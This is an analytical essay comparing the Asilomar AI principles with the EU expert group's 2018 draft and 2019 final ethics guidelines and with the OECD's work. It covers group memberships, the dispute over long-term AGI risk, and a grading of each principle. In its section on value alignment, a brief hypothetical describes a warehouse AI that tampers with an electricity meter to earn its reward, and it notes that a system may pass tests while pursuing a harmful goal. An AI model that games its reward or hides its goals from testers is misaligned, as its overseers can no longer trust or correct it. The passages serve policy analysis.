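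The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies may also have borrowed from the Asilomar text. Under Asilomar Principle 17, the power of highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert, the social and civic processes" on which society's health depends. On democracy, the group wrote that digital technologies should "support and improve the civic processes on which our democratic societies depend", and its preceding sentence uses the word "subverted". Asilomar Principle 16 is about choosing "how and whether to delegate decisions", and the group similarly wrote of "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions".

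Two such matches, in a document that cites Asilomar a few pages earlier, are more likely to be borrowing than chance. If so, the expert group had Asilomar's wording in June 2018, five months before AI4People published its paper, and in a text with much better official standing than that paper.

But little of the wording reached the draft guidelines. They state that AI systems must not interfere with democratic processes, but not that AI should improve them. The closest match to the second phrase is a remark that people are increasingly willing to "delegate decisions and actions to machines", which describes a trend and does not set a requirement.

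The ethicists had nothing on long-term risk to pass on to the official drafters. Their background section mentions reports that Google Brain had developed AI that builds AI better and faster than people can, but none of their nine principles concerns this kind of self-improvement or sets out precautions against a runaway AI system. The closest is sustainability, which refers to "continued prospering for mankind" and covers some of the same ground as Asilomar 21, but its recommended strategies give priority to environmental protection.

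### People who worked on more than one text

The groups' memberships overlapped considerably. The table leaves out people whose only known link to Asilomar is that they later worked with an attendee, unless they also connect two of the other groups.

| Person | Asilomar conference | AI4People paper | EU expert group | AIGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi | Organising committee | Co-author | Member | None known |
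| Jaan Tallinn | Funder and speaker | None known | Member | None known |
| Jack Clark | Attended | None known | None known | Member |
| Verity Harding | Attended | None known | None known | Member |
| Luciano Floridi | None known | Lead author | Member | None known |
| Raja Chatila | None known | Co-author | Member | None known |
| Virginia Dignum | None known | Co-author | Member | None known |
| Nozha Boujemaa | None known | None known | Member | Member |
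| Robert Kroplewski | None known | None known | Member | Member |

Rossi is the most direct link because she contributed to the conference, the AI4People paper and the expert group. Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was also in the expert group.

At least four of the thirteen AI4People authors, including Floridi, Chatila and Dignum, were on the expert group. This helps explain how the experts could adopt the five principles only 22 days after the paper came out. Cowls and Floridi (2018) had already introduced a set of five principles in June, the month of the expert group's first meeting, in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*.

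None of this shows who argued for which clause. The experts published their draft collectively, "without prejudice to the individual position" of members on specific points, and did not credit sentences to individuals. Rossi and Tallinn could have pressed for Asilomar's wording or preferred something else. The "do no harm" text also shows that having Asilomar people in the group was not enough to get the long-term principles into the main list. At most, their presence makes it unlikely that the group left those principles out because it didn't know about them.

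Jeroen van den Hoven, who drafted the rival source, the European Group on Ethics' statement, as its rapporteur, also directed Delft Design for Values, the institute that Dignum gave as her affiliation in the AI4People paper. The institute's March 2018 news item, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, called the statement the "cornerstone" of the guidelines that the Commission was planning. The institute had reason to promote its director's work, but Smuha's later account largely supports that description. The small size of this circle makes it harder to treat Asilomar, AI4People and the European ethicists as separate influences.

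### The weaker trail to the OECD

The OECD's own accounts of how it came to write principles begin before Asilomar. In *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, Karine Perset of the OECD traced the work to a G7 meeting in 2016. Japan then encouraged the OECD to analyse AI and hold events on it, and these events produced a fairly broad consensus that high-level principles were needed. *AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019), a set of slides from an OECD official, dates the G7 ministers' meeting to April 2016, an OECD conference on AI policy to October 2017, and AIGO's work to the period from September 2018 to February 2019.

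So the first impulse can't have come from Asilomar, which took place nine months after the G7 meeting, but the content could have. By the time AIGO started, the Asilomar list had been public for twenty months and was familiar to anyone who followed the subject. In its background to the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) describes a process with input from "a broad range of sources". Those sources could include Asilomar, but the phrase is not evidence that they did, and the Recommendation itself has no equivalent of the EU draft's footnote.

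The best evidence for a connection is therefore AIGO's membership, and it is weak. Clark and Harding were two of the 55 members on the OECD's list. Both were invited experts, whereas 33 members came from national delegations or the European Commission.

Asilomar's text may also have reached the OECD indirectly, through AI4People's paper and the EU draft. Both appeared while AIGO was at work, and Boujemaa and Kroplewski sat on the EU and OECD groups at the same time. Boujemaa also helped to moderate AIGO's subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. However, the EU draft had already lost Asilomar's most distinctive clauses.

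Other organisations with principles to promote had more direct access. Konstantinos Karachalios of IEEE was a full member of AIGO, and two IEEE colleagues contributed to its work. Nobody on the group's list represented the Future of Life Institute.

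## The dispute over long-term risk in the EU guidelines, December 2018 to April 2019

The expert group's December 2018 draft addressed the subject of Asilomar principles 19 to 23 only in sub-section 5.5, "Potential longer-term concerns", the last of five items in a section on critical concerns. By April 2019 the group had cut the passage to about half its length and moved the examples into a footnote, where it added that many people find them unrealistic.

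### What the experts wrote in December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence began sub-section 5.5 by stating that all current AI worked only in particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets. The experts also saw "critical long-term concerns", which they described as speculative by nature. They said such scenarios might be very unlikely but could in some cases cause very great harm. They concluded that it made sense to keep these areas in view and to "invest resources into minimizing epistemic indeterminacy" about them, which means funding research into how likely the dangers are and how bad they would be.

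They gave three examples, each with its own footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. Building them could create a great deal of suffering, and some of them might need rights of their own. Laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already announced this as their goal.
- Artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. These could make it harder to keep responsibility in human hands, and could threaten people's autonomy.
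- Unsupervised recursively self-improving AGI, which is close to the subject of Asilomar 22.

The third footnote, number 20 in the draft, contains an argument that Asilomar principle 22 lacks. Designers might carefully give an AGI human values, and it might then build a successor, which builds another, and so on. The designers checked only the first system, and nothing guarantees that each generation passes on its goals unchanged, so the later systems "might lose alignment with human values". An AGI with a goal arguably has a reason to build successors that share it, which makes drift less likely, but the experts claimed only that nobody could be assured of avoiding it. They added that research in this area should meet safety conditions. They also said that the problem did not arise with current systems, or with systems that only improve their internal models by gathering experience.

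The recommendation to fund research makes sense even for someone who thinks precautions are premature. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs €1 billion. There is a 5% chance that the danger is serious and the precaution is worth €10 billion, and a 95% chance that it is worth nothing. Its expected benefit is €0.5 billion, so a government that had to decide today should not buy it. If research could show which case is true, the government would buy the precaution only in the first case, for a net gain of €9 billion. At a 5% probability, that gain is worth €450 million on average, so the research is worth funding if it costs less than that.

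This reasoning depends on research being able to settle the matter. The experts weakened their own case in a fourth footnote, on "black swans", events so rare that perhaps nobody has ever observed one. They wrote that the probability of such an event "is not computable using scientific methods". If so, more research may never produce that probability, and it is unclear how they knew that it "may from today's perspective be very low". Research could still help in other ways, such as by showing whether a particular route to self-improvement is technically possible.

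The table compares sub-section 5.5 with the Asilomar principles.

| Asilomar principle | What the draft has | What the draft lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 19, capability caution | The possibility of AGI, though in a "very distant future" | Any advice against assuming an upper limit |
| 20, importance | Resources for research on long-term risks | Care and planning for advanced AI in general; the claim about the history of life |
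| 21, risks | Attention to unlikely but very harmful events | Efforts to reduce the risks themselves; the words "catastrophic or existential"; "must" |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | Safety conditions for research on self-improving AGI | Strict control measures; self-copying systems; "must" |
| 23, common good | Nothing | Any limit on what superintelligence is for, or on who benefits |

The draft therefore contained parts of Asilomar Principles 21 and 22, with softer verbs, and part of Principle 20. Sub-section 5.5 also covered artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents, which are not on the Asilomar list. Including them alongside self-improving AGI probably made the passage harder to defend, because a member could easily think that self-improving AGI deserved research but that machine suffering did not belong in a guide for companies.

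### The consultation

The experts printed two notices of disagreement. In the first, at the head of the section on critical concerns, they wrote that they had not agreed how far any of the listed areas raised concerns. The second applied only to sub-section 5.5, which they called "highly controversial". They asked for comments on the point in both notices.

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and the group met to discuss the results on 14 February. That left thirteen days for a first pass through more than 500 comments. According to Metzinger's (2019) slides for an event at the European Parliament, the group planned to identify the main points of discussion for that meeting, then revise the text again and write a summary of the feedback with its reply. The group published that summary with the final guidelines on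 8 April, and the Commission also released the comments of everyone who had agreed to publication.

Smuha described the comments on AGI and artificial moral agents as the "most blatant" example of conflicting opinions. Respondents disagreed about whether to include these subjects and, if so, how to describe them. She added that the expert group was divided in the same way. The consultation therefore could not settle the disagreement, as the experts had presumably hoped it would.

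Respondents also disagreed about tone. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, found the draft's account of AI "negative and unbalanced". It thought the statement "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks" was faint praise for a technology with so many proven benefits and so few serious harms. The Brussels office of the German Protestant Church (EKD, 2019) complained instead that the draft gave concrete examples of opportunities but was vague about risks, and called it "business-friendly".

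Few of the responses that organisations published themselves dealt with self-improving AI. In the "Long term risks" part of its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Humanist Federation called the group's lack of consensus "highly alarming" and suspected that money was behind it. But the risks it then discussed were discrimination by algorithms, commercial influence on medical decisions, and autonomous weapons. It described many of the threats as well documented, which is true of biased job advertising but not of recursive self-improvement. The federation seems to have read the two notices of disagreement as one.

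The summary of *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group* (2019), by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, recommends four areas of work: learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring different models of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technological and policy solutions. None of these headings mentions AGI, which is surprising because CSER exists to study the dangers that Asilomar 21 names. The centre may have thought practical measures would be more useful to the group than another contribution to a deadlocked argument. These responses give little sign of an organised campaign on either side of the AGI question.

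### What remained in April 2019

The group held its last meeting before publication on 18 and 19 March. According to Smuha, it considered AGI and artificial moral agents until the final hour, and no other point had caused as much discussion.

The final guidelines still have a paragraph on potential longer-term concerns, near the end of the document, in the section on opportunities and critical concerns. *No red lines*, a widely read article by Klöver and Fanta published soon after the guidelines, wrongly reported that the long-term passage had "disappeared completely" and that only a hint in a footnote was left. The footnote it quoted is attached to the surviving paragraph.

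| Element | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Domain-specific; people specify its targets | The same, almost word for word |
| Status of the concerns | One can identify them, though they are speculative | One can hypothesise them |
| Probability and harm | Probability perhaps very low; harm in some cases very high | High impact and uncertain developments |
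| Examples | Three, in the main text | Five, in a footnote: AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI" |
| Reasons for concern | A footnote for each example | None |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in view; invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view; assess them regularly |
| Research on self-improving AGI | Safety conditions | Nothing |
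| Black swans | No scientific way to compute their probability | Probability estimates are highly uncertain |
| Disagreement | A notice above the text | A remark in the footnote that many believe the examples unrealistic |

The biggest loss from the draft is footnote 20, which contained the argument about values drifting from one generation of AI to the next. Without it, the final guidelines mention that some people worry about AGI but don't explain why. They also drop the request for funding. The regular assessment they call for costs little and commits nobody to new research, and the experts did not specify who should carry it out or how often.

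A few changes were improvements. The new wording on black swans is more accurate, because a probability that nobody can compute exactly may still be roughly estimated. The experts also stopped suggesting that the probability was very low, which they had no way of knowing. The list of examples grew, but its purpose changed from illustrating the danger in December to illustrating what the experts disagreed about in April.

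The footnote that Klöver and Fanta quoted also differs from the printed one. Their version has "strong AI" where the guidelines have "Artificial General Intelligence", and "some of us" where the guidelines have only "some". The journalists wrote in German and another person translated the article, so the differences may have arisen in translation. The quotation could also come from an earlier version of the text.

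Their mistake was one of degree, and one member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, came close to making it too. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had worked on the long-term passage, published an opinion piece as the guidelines came out. The extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* include his statement that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes a more accurate line from the piece, in which Metzinger complained that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. The guidelines still mentioned the subject but omitted nearly everything that anybody would have had to do about it.

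Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, mentioned in the same post that he and Metzinger had prepared some text for the guidelines towards the end of the group's work. None of it reached the final version, and Häggström did not specify what it was about.

### The "red lines" were a separate loss

Metzinger also lost an argument about forbidding particular uses of AI, and accounts of the guidelines often treat the two defeats as one. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives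 then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. The final guidelines use neither that term nor "non-negotiable".

The four examples are the subjects of sub-sections 5.1 to 5.4 of the December draft, just before the long-term passage. By then, however, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was already calling them "critical concerns", and neither of the two lost expressions appears in that section. The weakening is clear in the wording on citizen scoring. In their account of fundamental rights, the experts wrote that governments should never systematically score citizens. A few pages later, under critical concerns, they only warned that large-scale scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" when it is disproportionate or conflicts with fundamental rights. The long-term passage was still intact at that point.

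At least part of the retreat on red lines came before the consultation, and the cuts to the long-term passage came after it.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had got the "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who led DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose members included Google, Apple and Microsoft, declined to comment. Pachl was an opponent with her own organisation's interests to defend, but she took part in the group's discussions, and her account fits Metzinger's. On long-term risks, however, the article attributes the pressure to two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who both co-wrote the AI4People paper, and not to any company or trade association.

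Metzinger also slightly overstated the loss of the red lines when he told the journalists that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. Smuha quotes a passage from the final guidelines in which certain fundamental rights, including human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Under the guidelines, developers who find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. But the guidelines do not list unacceptable applications. A company with a face-recognition product would have to decide for itself whether dignity ruled it out, and companies tend to decide such questions in their own favour.

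### Why the group cut the long-term passage

Metzinger blamed industry for the general weakness of the guidelines. In his opinion piece, as Haggstrom quotes it, he argued that companies cultivate ethical debates "to buy time" and delay effective regulation. The group's membership gives this some support. In his slides, Metzinger counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta also count 23 from companies, and adding lobby associations brings their total to 26, half the group. They also report that the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of SAP, and that the group had only four experts in ethics.

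But the seat count shows only how much influence industry could have had, not how industry used it. The group worked by consensus, so the company members could not outvote the others. Even in a ballot, the 23 of them would have needed four more votes for a majority, or one more if the lobby associations sided with them. Like almost any other member, they could block a clause. Smuha wrote that on the most controversial points, such as AGI, the dividing lines often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". This could also be true of other subjects, as with Bergmann, who worked for a company and helped to draft the red lines.

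Industry also had less reason to oppose this passage than to oppose red lines. A firm that sold scoring software or face recognition stood to lose business from a red line. The research proposed in sub-section 5.5 concerned systems that nobody had built, so hardly any company would have had to change a product. A cynical lobbyist might even have welcomed the passage, since work on artificial consciousness would leave regulators less time for credit scoring. Companies planning to build AGI would have had more to fear from safety conditions on research, but no member's account mentions pressure from them on this point.

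The expert group's later work also weakens the charge that industry wanted to postpone regulation. In June 2019, within three months of the guidelines, the same 52 experts published policy recommendations. According to Smuha, these called for the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines, so any attempt by the companies to keep such rules off the agenda had failed by then.

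Klöver and Fanta give a more specific explanation in their article, reporting that Dignum and Floridi "had threatened to withdraw" if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. They had interviewed several members of the group, but they do not attribute this claim to anyone by name, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. They mention that Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on an ethics board, but offer no evidence that Google cared about the passage. If Dignum and Floridi did make the threat, it would have carried weight, because a group with so few ethicists could hardly publish ethics guidelines after two of the best known had left.

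The article doesn't give their reasons either. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but utterly implausible, and that fear of them distracts people from real problems. That would be a principled reason to object to the passage, unlike protecting an industry. Weld had raised a similar worry about Asilomar 19, though he signed the list. The argument has some force for an official text, because including a subject gives it standing and may draw funding away from others. It is less convincing about a single paragraph at the end of a section. The paragraph prohibited nothing and called for more knowledge, which someone confident that the danger is unreal should expect to confirm their view.

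The concerns stayed in the document in a shorter form, yet nobody withdrew. Smuha records that every member signed, although the rules allowed any of them to attach a dissenting opinion. The signatories included Dignum and Floridi, who reportedly wanted the passage removed; Metzinger, who wanted it expanded; and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. Perhaps the threat to withdraw applied to stronger wording than the group finally adopted, or perhaps both sides compromised.

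Simple disagreement among members explains the details of the final text better than pressure from companies or a threat from two members. Smuha wrote that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. The final paragraph puts regular assessment under uncertainty, which most members accepted, in the main text and both opinions on the disputed part in a footnote. If industry or the two academics had simply won, there would have been no reason to keep the paragraph.

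Smuha worked for the Commission at the time and had some interest in describing an orderly compromise, but her account is compatible with the journalists'. Under a consensus rule, threatening to leave is one way to make disagreement count. The rule favours whoever wants less text, because any one member could block the long-term passage by withholding consent. The 90% rule at Asilomar had the same bias in a milder form, but the long-term principles passed there.

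### "Proportionately to the magnitude of the risk"

One sentence added to the final guidelines is closer to Asilomar 21 than anything in the December draft. The draft's summary of its first chapter ends with the advice to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern". In April the experts replaced this with advice to take adequate measures to reduce AI's risks, when appropriate and "proportionately to the magnitude of the risk". Principle 21 likewise calls for efforts to reduce risks, in proportion to their expected impact.

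How close the guidelines are to principle 21 depends on what "magnitude" means. In safety engineering, a risk normally combines the probability of an event with its severity. On that reading, the magnitude of a risk is much the same as its "expected impact" in principle 21. If magnitude meant only the size of the harm, the guidelines would be far more demanding, because human extinction would call for the greatest effort however improbable it was. The experts are very unlikely to have intended this, since a footnote in the document reports that many people consider AGI unrealistic.

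The guidelines are weaker than principle 21 in two other respects. The phrase "when appropriate" lets readers decide whether to act at all, whereas principle 21 uses "must". The experts also did not single out catastrophic or existential risks. In the same passage, their examples of harms that are difficult to anticipate or measure were harms to democracy, the rule of law, fair distribution and the human mind. These harms are serious, but people could recover from all of them.

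The experts probably arrived at the sentence independently, despite its resemblance to Asilomar. Proportionality is an ordinary principle of EU law, and respondents to the consultation had asked for it. ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators, invited the group to embed "strong proportionality and risk-based principles". The sentence appeared only after that consultation, although the experts could have consulted the Asilomar list from the start. The purposes also differ, since companies usually ask for proportionality so that harmless products escape heavy duties, while principle 21 is meant to increase the effort people put into guarding against unlikely disasters.

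### Grades for principles 19 to 23

| Principle | December 2018 draft | Final EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 19, capability caution | Recast | Recast |
| 20, importance | Narrowed | Absent |
| 21, risks | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | Narrowed | Absent |
| 23, common good | Absent | Absent |

Principle 19 is the most doubtful case. The final paragraph shares its theme, since the experts gave uncertainty about future developments as a reason to keep them in view. But principle 19 warns against assuming that AI will stop at some level, and the guidelines contain no such warning. Their footnote reports such an assumption without endorsing or rejecting it. A stricter reader could call the principle absent.

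The draft's call for research funding was its only match with principle 20, and the final guidelines dropped it. The remaining call for regular assessment is about risk, so it counts towards principle 21. The grade for principle 21 is based on that sentence and a more general one on proportionate measures. Neither contains the principle's full demand to plan for and reduce risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones.

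Footnote 20 of the draft reflected Principle 22 by setting safety conditions for research on self-improving AGI, but the final guidelines dropped it. Neither version included Principle 23. The footnote in the final version mentions superintelligence, which the draft passage had not, but only as another example of something many people believe to be unrealistic.

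## What the final EU guidelines kept of principles 1 to 18

Sixteen of the first eighteen Asilomar principles have a counterpart in the final EU guidelines, compared with two of the five long-term principles. The guidelines keep seven of the sixteen in full. The expert group kept most of the Asilomar material on finished AI systems and the people they affect, but much less of the material on how researchers should treat one another.

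### Three layers of guidance

The experts defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They assumed that developers would obey the law and wrote guidance only on the other two, in three chapters, each more concrete than the last. The first contains four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The second derives the seven requirements from these principles. The third is a list of assessment questions for teams to answer about their own systems. For example, prevention of harm leads to the requirement of technical robustness and safety, which leads to questions about how the system copes with an attack and what happens when it fails.

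The list was the least finished part of the guidelines. Smuha recalls that the experts wanted to test it on a few real uses of AI before publishing it, but did not have time before their nine-month deadline. They published it without that test, and according to the European Commission, a public trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. A revised list followed in 2020.

A subject can appear in all three chapters with different force, and its grade is based on the strongest wording. Some demands may be missing because EU law already covered them. Many commenters on the draft complained that it confused ethics with law, so a small "legal task force" went through the text to separate the two.

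| Asilomar principle | Closest passage in the EU guidelines | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1, research goal | AI as a means to human well-being | Kept |
| 2, research funding | Advice to foster research on the requirements | Narrowed |
| 3, science-policy link | None | Absent |
| 4, research culture | Trust and transparency towards users and the public | Recast |
| 5, race avoidance | None | Absent |
| 6, safety | Technical robustness and safety | Kept |
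| 7, failure transparency | Traceability | Narrowed |
| 8, judicial transparency | Explanation and audit in general | Narrowed |
| 9, responsibility | Accountability; precautions against misuse | Kept |
| 10, value alignment | Respect for fundamental rights | Recast |
| 11, human values | Respect for fundamental rights | Kept |
| 12, personal privacy | Privacy and data governance | Recast |
| 13, liberty and privacy | Respect for human autonomy | Kept |
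| 14, shared benefit | Societal and environmental well-being | Kept |
| 15, shared prosperity | Fairness | Narrowed |
| 16, human control | Human agency and oversight | Kept |
| 17, non-subversion | Society and democracy | Narrowed |
| 18, AI arms race | Autonomous weapons, as a critical concern | Recast |

### Safety, explanation and responsibility

Under the EU principle on preventing harm, AI systems "must be safe and secure", which is firmer than the "should" in Asilomar 6. Developers should start testing a system as early as possible and continue after it is in use, so the guidelines cover its whole operational lifetime. Developers should also build in a fallback plan. A system that runs into trouble might switch from statistical predictions to fixed rules, or stop and ask a human operator.

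Asilomar 6 also calls for proof of safety where feasible, and the EU text covers much of this through testing and reproducibility. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) summarises the requirement as a system giving the same results under the same conditions, so that people can describe its behaviour. An outsider can then repeat a test and check the developer's claims. That is enough to grade the principle "kept", whereas the OECD clause lost the demand for proof.

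Gasparotti and Hoffmann, who assessed the guidelines for the Freiburg think tank cep, accepted that safety should be proportionate to risk, since a music recommender doesn't need to meet the standards of a nuclear reactor. But they pointed out that the experts had set no standard, which encourages companies to play down their risks and then meet a minimum they set themselves. The criticism is fair, though it applies equally to Asilomar 6.

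Under Asilomar 7, it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, which is different from explaining a decision to the person it affects. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, and the bank truthfully explains that the system gave weight to her short employment record. If the real fault is that a clerk mislabelled thousands of old files in the training data, that explanation won't reveal it. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, investigators need sensor logs and software versions much more than a plain-language explanation.

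The true counterpart of Asilomar 7 is therefore the EU clause on traceability. Developers should document their data, labelling, algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later work out why a decision was wrong. This is narrower than Asilomar 7 in two ways. First, it concerns errors, but a system can also cause harm while working as designed. Second, the guidelines accept that the output of a "black box", a system whose inner workings people cannot follow, can't always be explained. In such cases they allow traceability, audits and openness about the system's capabilities instead, so a developer could do all of this and still not know why the harm occurred.

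The guidelines also demand a right to an explanation, and this too is conditional. It applies when a system significantly affects people's lives, and Gasparotti and Hoffmann note that developers must weigh it against accuracy. In an invented example, an opaque program misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and a transparent one misreads 80. Choosing the transparent program means 30 more errors, although doctors may catch more of them. Asilomar 7 doesn't mention this trade-off.

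The final EU guidelines kept no specific provision for courts. Asilomar 8 covers any involvement of an autonomous system in a judge's decision, and calls for a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Under the EU guidelines, only general clauses apply. The clause on explanations covers a prison sentence because it significantly affects someone's life, and the guidelines call for independent audits to be possible where a system affects fundamental rights. But the explanation need only be as good as the technology permits. A court using a black-box system could therefore satisfy the EU clause with documentation and an audit, but would still lack the satisfactory explanation that Asilomar 8 calls for. The guidelines also state that audits need not make trade secrets public, which may matter little in practice, since an auditor can inspect a program in confidence.

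The expert group seems to have thought voluntary duties insufficient here. According to Smuha, its policy recommendations of June 2019 included a proposal to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect human lives.

Asilomar 9 makes designers and builders of advanced systems responsible for shaping the moral consequences of use and misuse. The EU guidelines extend this responsibility to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI professionally, whether or not the system is advanced. One question on the assessment list is whether others could use the system for harm, and the suggested precautions include not deploying the system and not publishing the research. The accountability requirement adds procedures to follow afterwards, such as audits and reports of negative effects.

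### Values, rights and democracy

The most interesting change was to Asilomar 10, "Value Alignment", under which highly autonomous systems should be designed so that people can be assured that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence kept a general version of this idea in its draft guidelines, where "human-centric" AI meant that human values were always the primary consideration. In the final glossary, the group kept human values central but specified that they should be protected by respecting fundamental rights.

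There is a good case for calling this survival. The Asilomar list never defines human values, and people disagree about them, whereas the EU Charter sets out rights that elected governments have accepted and courts can interpret. Smuha similarly explains that the 52 experts needed common ground, and that human rights are often proposed as one of the best candidates for a universal morality, even though countries do not enforce them equally. On this view, the experts merely turned a vague phrase into something a developer could check.

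But rights protect people from certain kinds of treatment without determining what goals a machine should have. For example, a warehouse system designed to save electricity and rewarded for low meter readings might learn to tamper with the meter. This would violate no one's fundamental rights, yet the system would have the wrong goal. The EU requirement of robustness would cover this fault, because developers should ensure that a system behaves as they intend. Alignment in the Asilomar sense is broader, since the designers' intentions may themselves conflict with human values, and a system may behave well in every test while pursuing a goal that will lead it to behave badly later.

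The guidelines come closest to principle 10 in a passage on technical methods. Developers can build in rules about what a system must always or never do, and for systems that learn, they can restrict which plans the system considers and which actions it takes. These methods constrain behaviour without requiring anyone to show that the system's goals are good, so they would still be useful for a badly aligned system, perhaps especially for one. The guidelines kept the principle's values in the form of rights but dropped its demand for assurance about a system's own goals. Developers in 2019 would hardly have noticed the difference, because AI systems then mostly sorted, scored and recommended things.

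The idea in Asilomar 11 that AI should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity is the basis of the whole EU text. The guidelines go further than Asilomar on dignity, which developers may not trade off against anything else, and they also protect the diversity of people's values and ways of life.

Under Asilomar 12, people should have a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. The EU requirement on privacy also has a clause on access to data, but it covers the organisation's staff, who should see personal data only if they are qualified and need to. The clause doesn't give people access to their own data. Gasparotti and Hoffmann recommended that users should be able to view and correct what an AI system has collected about them.

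The guidelines are broader than Asilomar in another respect, since they cover information that a system generates or infers about a user. Bartosch and colleagues had criticised Asilomar 12 for omitting this. The Commission's own policy paper also restored the demand that the guidelines dropped, saying that citizens should have full control over their data. People in the EU already had a legal right to see their personal data, so the experts may have seen no need to repeat it. For someone in a country without such a law, its omission from the recast principle is a real loss.

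Under Asilomar 13, one of the few principles to use "must", the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty. The EU principle of human autonomy is as firm, because people must be able to keep full self-determination over themselves, and it applies even where a system uses no personal data. AI systems should not "unjustifiably" coerce, deceive or manipulate anyone, which leaves about as much room for exceptions as Asilomar's "unreasonably". The guidelines cover perceived liberty less clearly. A woman who suspects that cameras are identifying demonstrators may stay at home even if the cameras are switched off. The guidelines' passage on unjustified surveillance and threats to mental autonomy covers part of this, so principle 13 only just counts as kept.

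Under Asilomar 17, the power that people gain by controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve" the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. In the final guidelines, AI systems should "maintain and foster" democratic processes and must not undermine them. The draft had only prohibited interference, so adding the duty to maintain and foster these processes brought the text closer to Asilomar 17 and to the similar sentence in the European Group on Ethics' statement. Under the requirement on society and democracy, developers should also assess their system's effect on institutions, with particular care around elections.

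However, the EU clause applies to what a system does, while principle 17 applies to the power of whoever controls it. A company could own the most capable AI in the world, use its wealth and indispensability to dictate terms to governments, and still keep every product it sells neutral about elections. It would satisfy the guidelines but violate Asilomar 17. The principle is therefore graded "narrowed", although the EU clause covers many more systems than the principle does.

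### Benefit, prosperity and human control

The final guidelines dropped the draft's separate principle of beneficence, or doing good. Smuha lists it with AGI among the subjects the experts found most controversial, but doesn't give the arguments. One obvious difficulty is that a duty to do good requires much more of a company than a duty not to do harm. A photo filter that is harmless but serves no useful purpose, for example, meets only the second duty.

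The idea of benefit survived elsewhere, in one of the seven final requirements, "societal and environmental well-being". None of the draft's ten requirements was about the good of society or the environment. Under the new heading, the experts wrote that AI systems should "ideally" benefit all human beings, including future generations. The Commission's web page omits "ideally", which makes the sentence look stronger than it is. Even with that word, the experts' sentence closely matches Asilomar 14, under which AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Empowerment also appears in the requirement on human agency.

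The EU guidelines kept slightly less of Asilomar 15, which calls for AI's economic prosperity to benefit all of humanity. Their principle of fairness calls for an equal and just distribution of both benefits and costs, and the mention of costs is an improvement. But the seven requirements contain little about sharing wealth, and fairness there mainly means avoiding bias and giving people equal access to a product or service. The guidelines are also addressed mostly to those who build and use AI, who can't tax profits or pay benefits. Gasparotti and Hoffmann take the fairness principle to mean distribution "within society", which is narrower than all of humanity.

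The assessment list includes the risk of job losses, which developers should counteract. Gasparotti and Hoffmann show how hard this is to apply. If an AI system conducts job interviews with less discrimination than human managers do, applicants gain but some managers lose their jobs. The experts gave no way to decide whether society is better off.

Asilomar 16, under which people choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, is one of the principles that most clearly survived. The experts described three forms of oversight. With a human "in the loop", someone can intervene in every decision, though the experts thought this was often impossible or undesirable. With a human "on the loop", people can intervene during design and then monitor the system as it runs. With a human "in command", people oversee the system's overall effects and decide when, how and whether to use it. This last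 form covers almost all of Asilomar 16. The experts added that the less oversight people have over a system, the more thoroughly developers should test it. Like Asilomar 16, the guidelines don't define the appropriate level of human discretion, an omission to which Gasparotti and Hoffmann object.

### Autonomous weapons

The final guidelines keep the draft's passage on lethal autonomous weapons among the critical concerns. The experts still warn of an uncontrollable arms race and of wars in which people give up almost all control. They also still support the European Parliament's resolution calling for a common, legally binding EU position and for negotiations on an international ban.

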